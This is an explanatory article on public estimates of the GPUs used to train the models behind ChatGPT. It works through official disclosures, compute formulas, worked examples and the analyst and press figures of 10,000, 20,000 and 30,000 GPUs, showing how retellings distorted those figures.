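# How many GPUs trained ChatGPT, and how far public estimates of frontier training hardware can be trusted

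## What is being counted when people ask how many GPUs trained ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI trained the model by having it predict text across a vast collection of documents and tuning the parameters in the process. Training runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. The GPUs at issue are mostly data-centre chips from Nvidia, which released the V100 first, then the A100 and then the H100.

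OpenAI has never disclosed how many GPUs trained the models behind ChatGPT. Public estimates come from analysts' notes, press reports, leaks and outside calculations. People use them to work out what a model cost, how much electricity it took and how fast the industry is growing. Some estimates look contradictory only because they count different things.

The question can't be answered until someone specifies a model, because ChatGPT is a product and the model inside it has changed many times. OpenAI (2022) said at launch that it had built the first version by fine-tuning a GPT-3.5 model, which had finished training early that year on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. AIwire (2022) reported the week after the launch that OpenAI used the name GPT-3.5 for a series of models. GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and others followed, and later models did not always take more computation to train. According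 to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used to scale up training by about 100 times with each whole-numbered generation, yet GPT-5 took less computation than GPT-4.5.

Training also has stages, the first and usually the largest of which is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write sample conversations and rank the model's answers, then used both to adjust an existing GPT-3.5 model. Strictly, "training ChatGPT" could mean only that adjustment, but most people who ask mean the whole process, starting with pretraining.

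### Four different counts

Even for a specific model, a GPU count may refer to the GPUs used in the final training run, all the GPUs in the cluster, those used for experiments, or those that serve users.

The final training run is the one that produced the released model. A cluster is a group of GPUs connected so that they can work on one run, but a developer may use only part of it for that run. For example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of GPT-3.5, was trained on V100s on "part of" a cluster that Microsoft provided. In such cases, counting the whole cluster overstates the number of GPUs used in the run.

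Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) discloses the training hardware for a single model, yet a journalist could correctly report 6,144, 6,912 or about 10,500 GPUs. Pretraining used 6,144 GB300s, a much newer Nvidia chip. The company used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the others as spares, which ran less urgent jobs in the meantime, so the racks held 6,912 in total. A later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards the successful attempts, ran on about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks. Most of those GPUs generated the attempts, with between 3.9 and 5.4 doing so for every one that updated the model.

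Before and during the final run, developers train small versions, test ideas, restart failed attempts and build models that they never release. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from only a handful of cases, that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, with a median of 2.2. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone took about 14% as much computation as the main run, and the developers of OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.

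Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated a far more lopsided ratio, with final runs taking 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024. The two results are compatible, because Denain and Wu counted dollars and included all research computing, even for work that led to no released model. Experiments tend to leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably made up a larger share of the calculations than of the spending. A developer can also run experiments weeks earlier on the same machines as the final run, which adds GPU time without adding GPUs.

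Serving users, which the industry calls inference, takes GPUs for as long as the product exists. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, excluding what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Reports of OpenAI's total fleet combine inference with research and training, so they don't show the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s for all three at the end of 2025, up from around 100,000 two years earlier. The estimate converts the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed for its data centres into a number of chips.

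### Two ways to calculate training compute

Outsiders who want to get from one of these numbers to another go through training compute: the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. There are two standard ways to calculate the total, and the first starts from the hardware:

*training compute = number of GPUs × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilization*

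The seconds are the duration of the run. Peak FLOP/s is the number of operations per second that one chip can do under ideal conditions. For the 16-bit number formats common in training, Cottier and colleagues list 125 trillion per second (125 TFLOP/s) for the V100 and 312 for the A100. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) gives 989.4 for the H100. A wrong guess about the number format alone can put an estimate off by half. Denain and Wu used 1,513 for a model trained with 8-bit numbers on the H800, a variant of the H100 with the same 16-bit peak.

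Utilization, also called model FLOP utilization (MFU), is the share of the chips' peak computing speed that a training run achieves. It is always well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the group's guide to filling gaps in its database of AI models, gives 30 to 50% as typical for large training runs.

Real cases fall on both sides of that range. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports, using a measurement from OpenAI, that GPT-3 ran at 24.6 TFLOP/s per V100, about 20% of peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% of peak on H100s, for a small job that would occupy 128 of them for about five days.

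The second method ignores the hardware and counts the arithmetic:

*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

A token is a word or piece of a word that a model processes as a unit, and training tokens are all the tokens it processes during training, including repeats. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues derived the factor of 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as much computation, adding another 4 FLOP. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues also left it out, and estimated that it usually makes up less than 10% of the total computation for the models they examined.

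The formula uses active parameters because some models have a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. In GPT-3 every parameter is active. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, but only 23.4 billion are active for any one token, so using the total in the formula would give an answer 21 times too high.

Epoch AI prefers counting wherever the inputs are available, since the hardware method usually needs a guess at utilization. Reflection AI published enough about Beam to use both methods, which gives an idea of how much that guess can matter. Beam processed 23.8 trillion tokens in pretraining, so counting gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (usually written 3.3e24). The hardware method multiplies 6,144 GPUs, 21.9 days, a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s per GPU and an average utilization of 18%, which gives 4.7e24 FLOP,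 about 40% more.

Lost time explains most of the difference. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that contributed to the finished model. The rest went to crashes, restarts, repeated work, and 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. Correcting for this brings the hardware estimate to 3.6e24, within 10% of the count. An outsider who knew the GPUs and the dates, but had to assume the typical 30 to 50% utilization, would have overestimated the total by a factor of 2.3 to 3.9.

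### GPT-3 in GPU-days

GPT-3 is a convenient example because Brown and colleagues published the inputs, 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Six times their product is 3.14e23 FLOP.

An A100 at 30% utilization would do about 94 trillion operations per second, or 8.1e18 per day. At that rate, repeating the run would take roughly 39,000 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one GPU running for one day. A thousand A100s would need about 39 days, and ten thousand would need about four if utilization stayed at 30% on the larger cluster.

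OpenAI used V100s, and two published calculations for that chip look very different. *Carbontracker* (2020) gives about 310 GPUs running for 90 days, while Patterson and colleagues give 10,000 GPUs running for 14.8 days. The table compares both on the same basis, alongside some other assumptions.

| Chip and utilization | GPU-days for GPT-3 | With 1,000 GPUs | With 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
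| V100, about 20% (Patterson and colleagues) | 148,000 | 148 days | 15 days |
| V100, 100% (*Carbontracker*) | 28,000 | 28 days | 2.8 days |
| A100, 30% | 39,000 | 39 days | 3.9 days |
| A100, 50% | 23,000 | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| H100, 30% | 12,000 | 12 days | 1.2 days |

The two V100 counts, 310 and 10,000, differ by a factor of 32. Only a factor of about five reflects a difference in total GPU time, almost entirely because *Carbontracker* assumed the chips ran at full peak speed. The remaining factor of six comes from spreading the work over 90 days for the lower count and 14.8 days for the higher.

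Patterson and colleagues' estimate of the total work in GPU-days is the one to use, because it is based on a measured speed. Their count of 10,000 GPUs is less certain. The 14.8 days is the total FLOP divided by the combined measured speed of 10,000 chips, so 5,000 chips running for about a month would fit the same measurements equally well.

A GPU count is of little use in describing a model unless the training time is also known. Cottier and colleagues estimated costs using chip-hours because they could establish those more often and more reliably than either the number of chips or the training time. The leaked figures for GPT-4 include a duration, but the widely quoted figure of 20,000 GPUs from the market-research firm TrendForce does not. At 30% utilization, 20,000 A100s could complete GPT-3's training in two days, or 46 times over in three months.

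## What have OpenAI and its suppliers disclosed, and why does the rest come from leaks?

OpenAI and its main suppliers, Microsoft and Nvidia, have published some of the four terms in the hardware formula (GPUs, duration, peak speed and utilization) for some models, but not all four for any model behind ChatGPT. The table lists what they have published, with a dash for each term that the official statements discussed below don't specify.

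| Model | Chip | GPUs and time | Speed per GPU | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100 | "part of" a cluster | 24.6 TFLOP/s | 3.14e23 FLOP |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | – | – | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | H100 | 2.1 million GPU-hours | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | Hopper and Blackwell, mix unknown | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (2026) | Blackwell | – | – | – |
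| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Blackwell | more than 100,000 GPUs, time unknown | – | – |

### GPT-3 and the 10,000-GPU machine

GPT-3 is still the best documented of these models. Brown and colleagues published the training compute for all eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and showed how they calculated it. They named the chip but didn't say how many GPUs they used or how long training took. A year later, OpenAI gave Patterson and colleagues the measured speed, so the only unknown left is how the 148,000 GPU-days divide between the number of GPUs and the training time.

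In May 2020, Microsoft announced that it had built a single supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, with 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 CPU cores. The 10,000 figure is a possible upper limit on the number of GPUs that trained ChatGPT. Microsoft ranked the system among the five most powerful publicly known machines, but in the announcement it did not name the type of GPU or any model that would train on it. The Register's *Microsoft claims it has spun up a top-five AI supercomputer* (2020) noted in its headline that Microsoft would not reveal the full specifications.

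Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, linked this cluster to GPT-3 four years later, at the company's Build conference in 2024. If this was the cluster that Brown and colleagues used part of, GPT-3 trained on fewer than 10,000 GPUs and took more than 15 days. Scott also described the GPT-4 machine, which Microsoft delivered in 2022, but indicated its size only by comparing the GPT-3 machine to a shark, the GPT-4 machine to an orca and the newest one to a whale.

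### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI gave no hardware figures for GPT-3.5, which it later called a test run of a rebuilt training system. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI said it was withholding the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It also planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

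Training compute is nevertheless central to the report. Before GPT-4 was finished, its developers predicted how well it would perform from small models that had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. One of the things they predicted was the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for which they fitted this curve:

*L(C) = aCᵇ + c*

Here C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants that make the curve match the small models. OpenAI could publish the resulting plots without revealing any totals because it set GPT-4's compute to 1 and expressed the other models' compute as fractions of it. Measuring C in different units changes only the constant a, so the curve fits just as well. Readers can see that the prediction worked but can't tell whether GPT-4 took 10²⁴ FLOP or 10²⁶. An absolute figure for even one small model on the plots would have revealed GPT-4's total.

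### GPU-hours for the open models

OpenAI disclosed more about gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models it released in August 2025 with weights that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million H100-hours, and the smaller one took almost ten times fewer. The number of GPUs can't be worked out from these totals alone, because the larger model could have been trained on 1,000 H100s in about three months or on 10,000 in about nine days.

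Converting those hours to FLOP requires a guess at utilization. At the usual guess of 30% of the H100's 16-bit peak, the larger model would have taken 2.2e24 FLOP. Since it has only 5.1 billion active parameters, the counting formula then implies about 73 trillion training tokens, about three times Beam's 23.8 trillion. OpenAI says only that the dataset contains "trillions of tokens". If the model trained on as many tokens as Beam, utilization would have been about 10%. Unless the dataset was extraordinarily large, either the chips ran well below typical utilization or the 2.1 million hours include more than pretraining.

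The smaller model has 70% as many active parameters as the larger one but needed only about a tenth of the GPU-hours. Its training must have used far fewer tokens, run the chips much more efficiently, or both. So even an official GPU-hour figure can leave total compute uncertain by a factor of several.

### From chip names to "more than 100,000 GPUs"

Nvidia has mostly disclosed the types of chips used for the models inside ChatGPT. In a post it updated in February 2026, Nvidia said that OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 on systems including Hopper, the chip generation that contains the H100, and GB200 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 GPUs of the newer Blackwell generation. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had trained entirely on GB200 NVL72. OpenAI was less specific about GPT-5.2 in a statement quoted by Wccftech, saying that the H100, H200 and GB200 NVL72 "underpin" its training infrastructure.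 That describes the company's hardware as a whole, and not necessarily the chips that trained GPT-5.2.

The chip's name and number format are enough to determine the peak speed of the GPUs used for GPT-5.3-Codex, but not for GPT-5.2, because neither company gave the proportions of old and new chips. Nvidia says GB200 NVL72 trains the largest model in an industry benchmark three times as fast as Hopper, so work that takes a given number of Hopper GPUs could take about a third as many Blackwells. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also says in the post that training frontier models takes "tens of thousands, even hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, referring to the industry in general.

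OpenAI came closest to giving a count in September 2026, when it announced GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing the model as "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that the model had trained on "~100K+" Grace Blackwell NVLink72.

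Huang's wording left the unit unclear because NVLink72 is the name of the 72-GPU rack. PC Gamer took the figure to mean server racks, which would be at least 7.2 million GPUs, more than four times Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) gave the unit as GPUs, which agrees with Brockman.

Brockman's remark also limits the estimates for earlier models. If Astra was the first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, every previous OpenAI run used 100,000 or fewer. For Astra, the remark gives only a minimum GPU count, with no duration or utilization. Based on the peak speed of Beam's GB300s, 100,000 GPUs would do about 1e26 FLOP in 30 days at 18% utilization, or 1.2e27 in 120 days at 50%. Both combinations are plausible, and their totals differ by a factor of 11.

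Other official GPU counts are not counts for any particular training run. Huang also wrote that another 400,000 GPUs were about to come online, but he gave neither a date nor a purpose, as 박 (2026) pointed out in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다*. In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced a cluster of more than 4,600 GB300s for OpenAI. Buck, in *Microsoft Azure Unveils World's First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, specified that the companies had built it for inference, so the number should not be quoted as the size of a training cluster. Similarly, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes how OpenAI serves a fast version of Astra on Blackwell GPUs, not how it trained the model.

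### Why companies keep the numbers private

OpenAI's competitive reason for secrecy is easier to understand than its safety reason. A rival that knew the training compute could estimate roughly what it would cost to catch up. If it also knew the hardware and the size of the model, it could work out how efficiently OpenAI trains. The safety argument is presumably that details of the method would help others build equally capable models with fewer precautions. A GPU count alone would help them little, since they would still need the design, the data and the money.

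OpenAI's disclosures since then fit the competitive explanation better. It published GPU-hours for models whose weights and architecture rivals could inspect anyway. It gave a minimum figure for Astra at the launch, when a very large number was good publicity. PC Gamer noted that there were rumours at the time of an OpenAI stock-market listing.

Companies that aren't racing to build the largest model can be more open. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the information company Thomson Reuters made by further training Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The paper discloses that the team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 GPUs, and that the final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. If all 368 GPUs ran throughout, the company paid no more than about $2.40 per GPU-hour.

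### Who knows the numbers, and how they get out

OpenAI can't keep its hardware entirely secret because it depends on other companies to build, supply and pay for it. Each company knows different details, so leaks and announcements rarely include the same terms of the formula.

OpenAI's staff can know all the figures for a training run. Some of what they know reaches the public with permission, as when Brockman gave an interview or OpenAI shared its measured speed with Patterson and colleagues. The rest comes from people who talk without permission. Only someone with access to the run is likely to know its duration and utilization, so an inside leak can be much more informative than a supplier's announcement. It is also harder to check, since the source usually can't be named.

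Microsoft builds clusters for OpenAI and has an interest in advertising them to other cloud customers. It has released figures on them at product launches and conferences, but these describe the machines rather than the training runs done on them.

Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold and to whom. Its sales are a good guide to the size of OpenAI's fleet because OpenAI said in March 2026, according to 박, that most of its systems for training and serving models use Nvidia GPUs. Sales are a much weaker guide to which of those chips trained a given model. They may also become a poorer guide to the fleet, since OpenAI now has its own chip, Jalapeño. Friar (2026) announced the chip's first measured performance results in August in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*.

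*The leaked OpenAI numbers are a brutal frontier-economics lesson* (2026), a Jason vs the Noise blog post about leaked financial documents, puts OpenAI's 2025 spending at about $34 billion. Roughly $10.59 billion of that went to Microsoft for research and development, most likely for infrastructure. These are second-hand figures, not official filings. If they are accurate, the payment to Microsoft would rent about 500,000 GPUs for a year at the Thomson price of $2.40 an hour.

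The leaked total doesn't show how OpenAI divided the money among models, experiments and failed attempts. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of the company's R&D computing spending in 2024. Financial leaks can put an upper limit on how much computing OpenAI could have bought, but estimating the number of GPUs in a training cluster from them requires several more assumptions.

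### What developers must document, and what they publish

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record much of the missing information but not to publish it. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose AI models on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation. For most such models, it must cover the computational resources used in training (the Act gives the number of FLOP as an example), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. An official who knew the total FLOP, the training time, and the type of chip could estimate the number of GPUs.

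The developer has to provide this documentation only if the European Commission's AI Office or a national regulator requests it. The authorities must protect any trade secrets it contains. Businesses that build products on the model receive different documents, which need not include training compute. The public gets a summary of the training data.

The Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers must notify the Commission of any model that meets this threshold. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk. Readers can learn very little about compute from the list, because a model just over the threshold would appear in the same way as one trained with a hundred times more compute, and the Commission can also add models for other reasons.

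Voluntary disclosure hasn't filled the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, and training compute was one of the topics on which they disclosed least. Nine of the questions concern compute, including the amount used in the final run, the amount including experiments, the duration, and the quantity and type of hardware. A company that answered all nine would give outsiders everything they need, since they could calculate hardware utilization from the answers.

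The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the questions, added companies and raised the standard for several answers. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed training compute of 6e23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI's score fell 14 points that year. Among the six companies in all three editions, it dropped from second place in 2023 to second-to-last in 2025.

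Developers that release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose how they trained it. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged only 30 points. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than those that hadn't, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

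## Where do the figures of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 GPUs come from?

People who ask how many GPUs trained ChatGPT are usually told 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000. These figures began circulating between January and March 2023, when investors were trying to work out what ChatGPT was worth to Nvidia. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, wrote that training had used 10,000 GPUs. KeyBanc, an American bank, said ChatGPT was using about 10,000 A100 GPUs. The 20,000 and 30,000 figures both come from one TrendForce press release.

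People often confuse these figures with two others from the same months. In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, an article for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Ahmad (2023) calculated how many A100s OpenAI needed to serve ChatGPT's users. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had built OpenAI a machine with tens of thousands of A100s.

| Source | Date | GPUs | Chip | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
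| UBS | 16 January 2023 | 10,000 | Nvidia, type not given | training ChatGPT |
| Patel and Ahmad | 9 February 2023 | 28,936 | A100 | serving ChatGPT |
| TrendForce | 1 March 2023 | around 20,000 | A100, as a basis for calculation | training the GPT model of 2020 |
| TrendForce | 1 March 2023 | above 30,000 | A100, as a basis for calculation | future commercial use of ChatGPT |
| Bloomberg | 13 March 2023 | tens of thousands | A100 | Microsoft's machine for OpenAI |
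| KeyBanc | by March 2023 | around 10,000 | A100 | "using", purpose not given |

None of the training figures came with a duration.

### The 10,000 GPUs and Microsoft's 2020 machine

Arcuri's number reached the public through Fierce Electronics' *ChatGPT runs 10K Nvidia training GPUs with potential for thousands more*. The "Update" in the article's headline refers to OpenAI letting paying users choose, from 9 February, between the default ChatGPT and a faster version called Turbo. The update did not change the 10,000 figure.

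The most likely origin of the number is the supercomputer that Microsoft announced in May 2020, which had 10,000 GPUs. Arcuri could have heard the figure from someone at OpenAI or one of its suppliers, but the rest of the note makes that doubtful. UBS expected GPT-4 to be text-only, but the model OpenAI announced two months later also accepts images. Arcuri also treated the training GPUs as the capacity of the live service, writing that ChatGPT's outages suggested 10,000 was "clearly not enough capacity". Outages are poor evidence about the training cluster, because a company can train a model on one set of machines and serve it from another.

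If the 10,000 figure comes from Microsoft's announcement, it describes a machine from the GPT-3 era. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, presented a timeline in 2024 that lists the May 2020 machine as having 10,000 V100s, according to Lockwood's *Microsoft supercomputers*. GPT-3.5 finished training more than a year and a half after the announcement, possibly on different chips.

Later in 2023, the BBC's *Nvidia*, a profile of the company, combined the two claims, saying without a source that ChatGPT had trained on 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in a Microsoft supercomputer. It next quotes Ian Buck, Nvidia's head of accelerated computing, who called the machine "one of many supercomputers" built with the company's chips, in a remark that neither confirms nor disputes the number.

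Fierce Electronics also asked ChatGPT, and its reply included the phrase "a large cluster of GPUs, such as 10,000 Nvidia GPUs." This isn't independent evidence, because the model's training data ended in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The number could only have come from the question or from older text, such as coverage of Microsoft's machine.

KeyBanc's figure of 10,000 may not be a count of training GPUs. According to Saleem's March 2023 article, *NVIDIA Upgraded by Morgan Stanley*, the bank said that ChatGPT was using around 10,000 A100s, worth about $100 million in revenue to Nvidia. The claim was in the present tense, which suggests that the chips were serving users at the time. The revenue figure is the count multiplied by $10,000, the bottom of the price range that Tom's Hardware gave for an A100.

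KeyBanc could have got its count from a supplier, but a round number that matches a public one is weak evidence of that. Saleem's article is also an unreliable source for the bank's exact wording, because it lists a single A100 at 5 petaFLOP/s, the speed TrendForce gave for the DGX A100, a system containing eight A100s.

### Testing TrendForce's 20,000

TrendForce's original statement is narrower than most versions of it. The firm estimated that training OpenAI's 2020 GPT model had taken around 20,000 GPUs. It said the model had almost 180 billion parameters, which identifies it as GPT-3. The firm also said it based its estimates on the A100, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. Even if the estimate were right, 20,000 would be the equivalent number of A100s, not the number of GPUs OpenAI used.

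The estimate can be tested, because GPT-3's training compute is public. At 30% utilization, an A100 does about 8.1e18 FLOP per day, so the training time would be:

*3.14e23 ÷ (20,000 × 8.1e18) ≈ 1.9 days*

At a very poor 10% utilization, the same GPUs would still finish in less than six days.

A two-day run is physically possible, but it doesn't match the public information about the actual run. If OpenAI used Microsoft's 2020 machine, it had at most 10,000 V100s, and training would have taken about 15 days at the speed OpenAI measured. The peak speed of 10,000 V100s equals that of about 4,000 A100s, a fifth of TrendForce's figure of 20,000.

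TrendForce described its numbers as estimates and didn't claim to have a source inside OpenAI. Its press release didn't show how it calculated them, so we can only guess why the result is high. A total in GPU-days may have been mistaken for a number of GPUs, since GPT-3 would take 20,000 A100-days to train at 58% utilization. Or the firm may have assumed a very short training time. Either way, the 20,000 figure is a poor calculation about GPT-3 and gives no separate evidence about GPT-3.5.

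### The 30,000 and the cost of serving users

TrendForce's other number is a forecast that the GPUs needed for "the commercialization of the GPT model (or ChatGPT)" would eventually pass 30,000. The firm didn't say when this would happen or how many users it assumed.

Patel and Ahmad had published a similar result three weeks earlier, and they listed their assumptions. They assumed that 13 million daily users each received 15 responses, averaging 2,000 tokens, from a model the size of GPT-3, and that the GPUs were idle half the time and cost $1 an hour. They calculated that this would take 28,936 A100s in 3,617 servers and cost $694,444 a day. TrendForce may have rounded their GPU count up or made a similar calculation.

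The estimate is at least physically possible. Those assumptions imply 390 billion tokens a day. Generating a token takes only the forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, so the service would need about 1.4e23 FLOP a day, which equals GPT-3's entire training computation every 2.3 days. Each GPU would average 55 TFLOP/s, less than a fifth of the A100's 16-bit peak.

The assumptions are much less certain than the arithmetic. The assumed response of 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, very long for a chat. If the average were 500 tokens, the same method would give roughly 7,200 GPUs, fewer than KeyBanc's 10,000. The model may also have needed less compute to run than GPT-3, especially after OpenAI introduced the faster Turbo version. Patel and Ahmad invited readers to challenge their inputs and described the estimate only as "in the correct ballpark".

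Willison (2024) quoted a July 2024 press report that cited a person with knowledge of the servers OpenAI rented from Microsoft. This person said the servers were equivalent to 350,000 A100s, of which about 290,000 were running ChatGPT. That is almost ten times TrendForce's forecast, made less than a year and a half earlier. The leak shows how quickly a count of serving GPUs goes out of date, but not that 30,000 was wrong for early 2023, because ChatGPT's use had grown in the meantime.

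### Bloomberg's tens of thousands of A100s

Bloomberg's report is the best sourced of the group, because Microsoft executives spoke on the record. According to TechSpot's summary of it, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on a supercomputer made of tens of thousands of A100s. Microsoft published its own account the same day, in which Nidhi Chappell, head of product for Azure high-performance computing, described learning to operate "literally tens of thousands of co-located GPUs" on a single type of fast network.

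Chappell gave less detail about individual training runs, saying that "these jobs span thousands of GPUs" and last for weeks. Both descriptions can be true if OpenAI used only part of the machine for each run, as it did with GPT-3. Microsoft didn't name the A100 in its account or say how many chips each model used.

It is also risky to apply Bloomberg's number to the first ChatGPT because of when the report appeared. OpenAI announced GPT-4 the next day, and Microsoft had delivered the machine for GPT-4 in 2022. GPT-3.5 had finished training early that year, so the tens of thousands of GPUs may include some that arrived too late to train it.

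Microsoft's spending offers a rough check on the size of the machine. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft spent hundreds of millions on Azure infrastructure to make ChatGPT happen* (2023) repeated Bloomberg's figure of "several hundred million dollars", and TechSpot reported that Scott Guthrie, the executive in charge of Microsoft's cloud, put the cost higher. Tom's Hardware gave a price of $199,000 for a DGX A100, or about $25,000 per GPU including its share of the server. At that price, 20,000 GPUs would cost around $500 million. Guthrie's remark is consistent with a machine of that size but doesn't rule out a larger one, and a buyer as large as Microsoft would expect a discount.

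### What the figures were for

UBS and KeyBanc were advising investors on Nvidia, so they needed only a rough count of chips. A GPU brings Nvidia the same revenue whether OpenAI uses it for training or for serving users, and however long a training run lasts. Tom's Hardware did a similar calculation from TrendForce's forecast, multiplying 30,000 GPUs by $10,000 to get $300 million.

Doubling or halving the GPU count would hardly have changed an investor's outlook for Nvidia. The company's data-centre business was selling more than $3.6 billion of products a quarter, so KeyBanc's $100 million was less than 3% of one quarter's sales. But the same error would put an estimate of training compute off by a factor of two.

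Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia to Win Big From ChatGPT as Data Center Unit Continues Growth* reported in January 2023 that Atif Malik of Citigroup expected ChatGPT to bring Nvidia $3 billion to $11 billion in sales over 12 months. Malik multiplied the number of words he projected the chatbot would generate by Nvidia's revenue per word, without using a GPU count. At $10,000 each, those sales would equal 300,000 to 1.1 million A100s, or 30 to 110 times KeyBanc's count. Malik was forecasting a year of rapid growth and KeyBanc was describing the present, but the gap gives an idea of how widely estimates could vary on the available evidence.

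That October, KeyBanc analyst John Vinh expected Microsoft and OpenAI to buy 450,000 Nvidia GPUs that year for $11 billion, or about $24,000 each, according to Benzinga. This is an estimate of purchases and doesn't show the size of a training cluster. The same caution applies to the bank's earlier figure of 10,000.

### How retelling changed the claims

News sites began changing TrendForce's wording almost immediately. The firm had written about what "the GPT model needed to process training data in 2020". Tom's Hardware turned this into "ChatGPT required around 20,000 units to process training data", which replaced GPT-3 with a product that came out more than two years later. TechRadar then wrote in *Most formidable supercomputer ever is warming up for ChatGPT 5* that ChatGPT "was trained on more than 20,000 GPUs, according to TrendForce", which changed "around" to "more than" and omitted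 the A100.

The 30,000 figure changed in two ways. Windows Central's *ChatGPT may need 30,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Should PC gamers be worried?* also gave it as the number needed to run ChatGPT, but turned a minimum into a maximum by writing "as many as 30,000" where TrendForce had written "above 30,000". Hayadan, an Israeli science site, said 30,000 GPUs were used to train a 6-billion-parameter version of ChatGPT over several months. The number probably comes from TrendForce, but the claim is absurd. In three months at 30% utilization, 30,000 A100s would do about 2.2e25 FLOP. By the counting formula, a model that small would have to process 600 trillion tokens to use that much compute, 2,000 times as many as GPT-3.

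Some writers repeated the figure of 10,000 but changed the chip or the model. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's early investment in AI bears fruit* said Microsoft had revealed that its supercomputer for OpenAI used 10,000 A100s. If the writer meant the 2020 machine, which used V100s, the article made it sound two and a half times as fast as it was. An LSE exhibition text said GPT-4 had trained on "more than 10,000" GPUs. That is true if the leaked figure of about 25,000 A100s is right, but it is of little use as an estimate.

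Press coverage also applied claims about a future model to the current one. Wccftech wrote that analysts believed the current ChatGPT model was training on around 25,000 GPUs, compared with 10,000 for the "BETA", but the analysts it then quoted were writing about "GPT 5".

These changes can lead to wrong conclusions about other systems. TechRadar used TrendForce's figure in an article about Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where researchers had trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 1,024 AMD GPUs. The article presented this as far fewer GPUs than such a model would ordinarily need. The researchers had measured 69.2 TFLOP/s per GPU, and at that speed 1,024 GPUs would take 51 days to repeat GPT-3's training. TrendForce's 20,000 A100s would take two days and use about a quarter less GPU time. TechRadar noticed that the Frontier researchers hadn't said how long training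 would take and asked them, but TrendForce hadn't given a training time either.

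## How many GPUs did the first ChatGPT model probably need?

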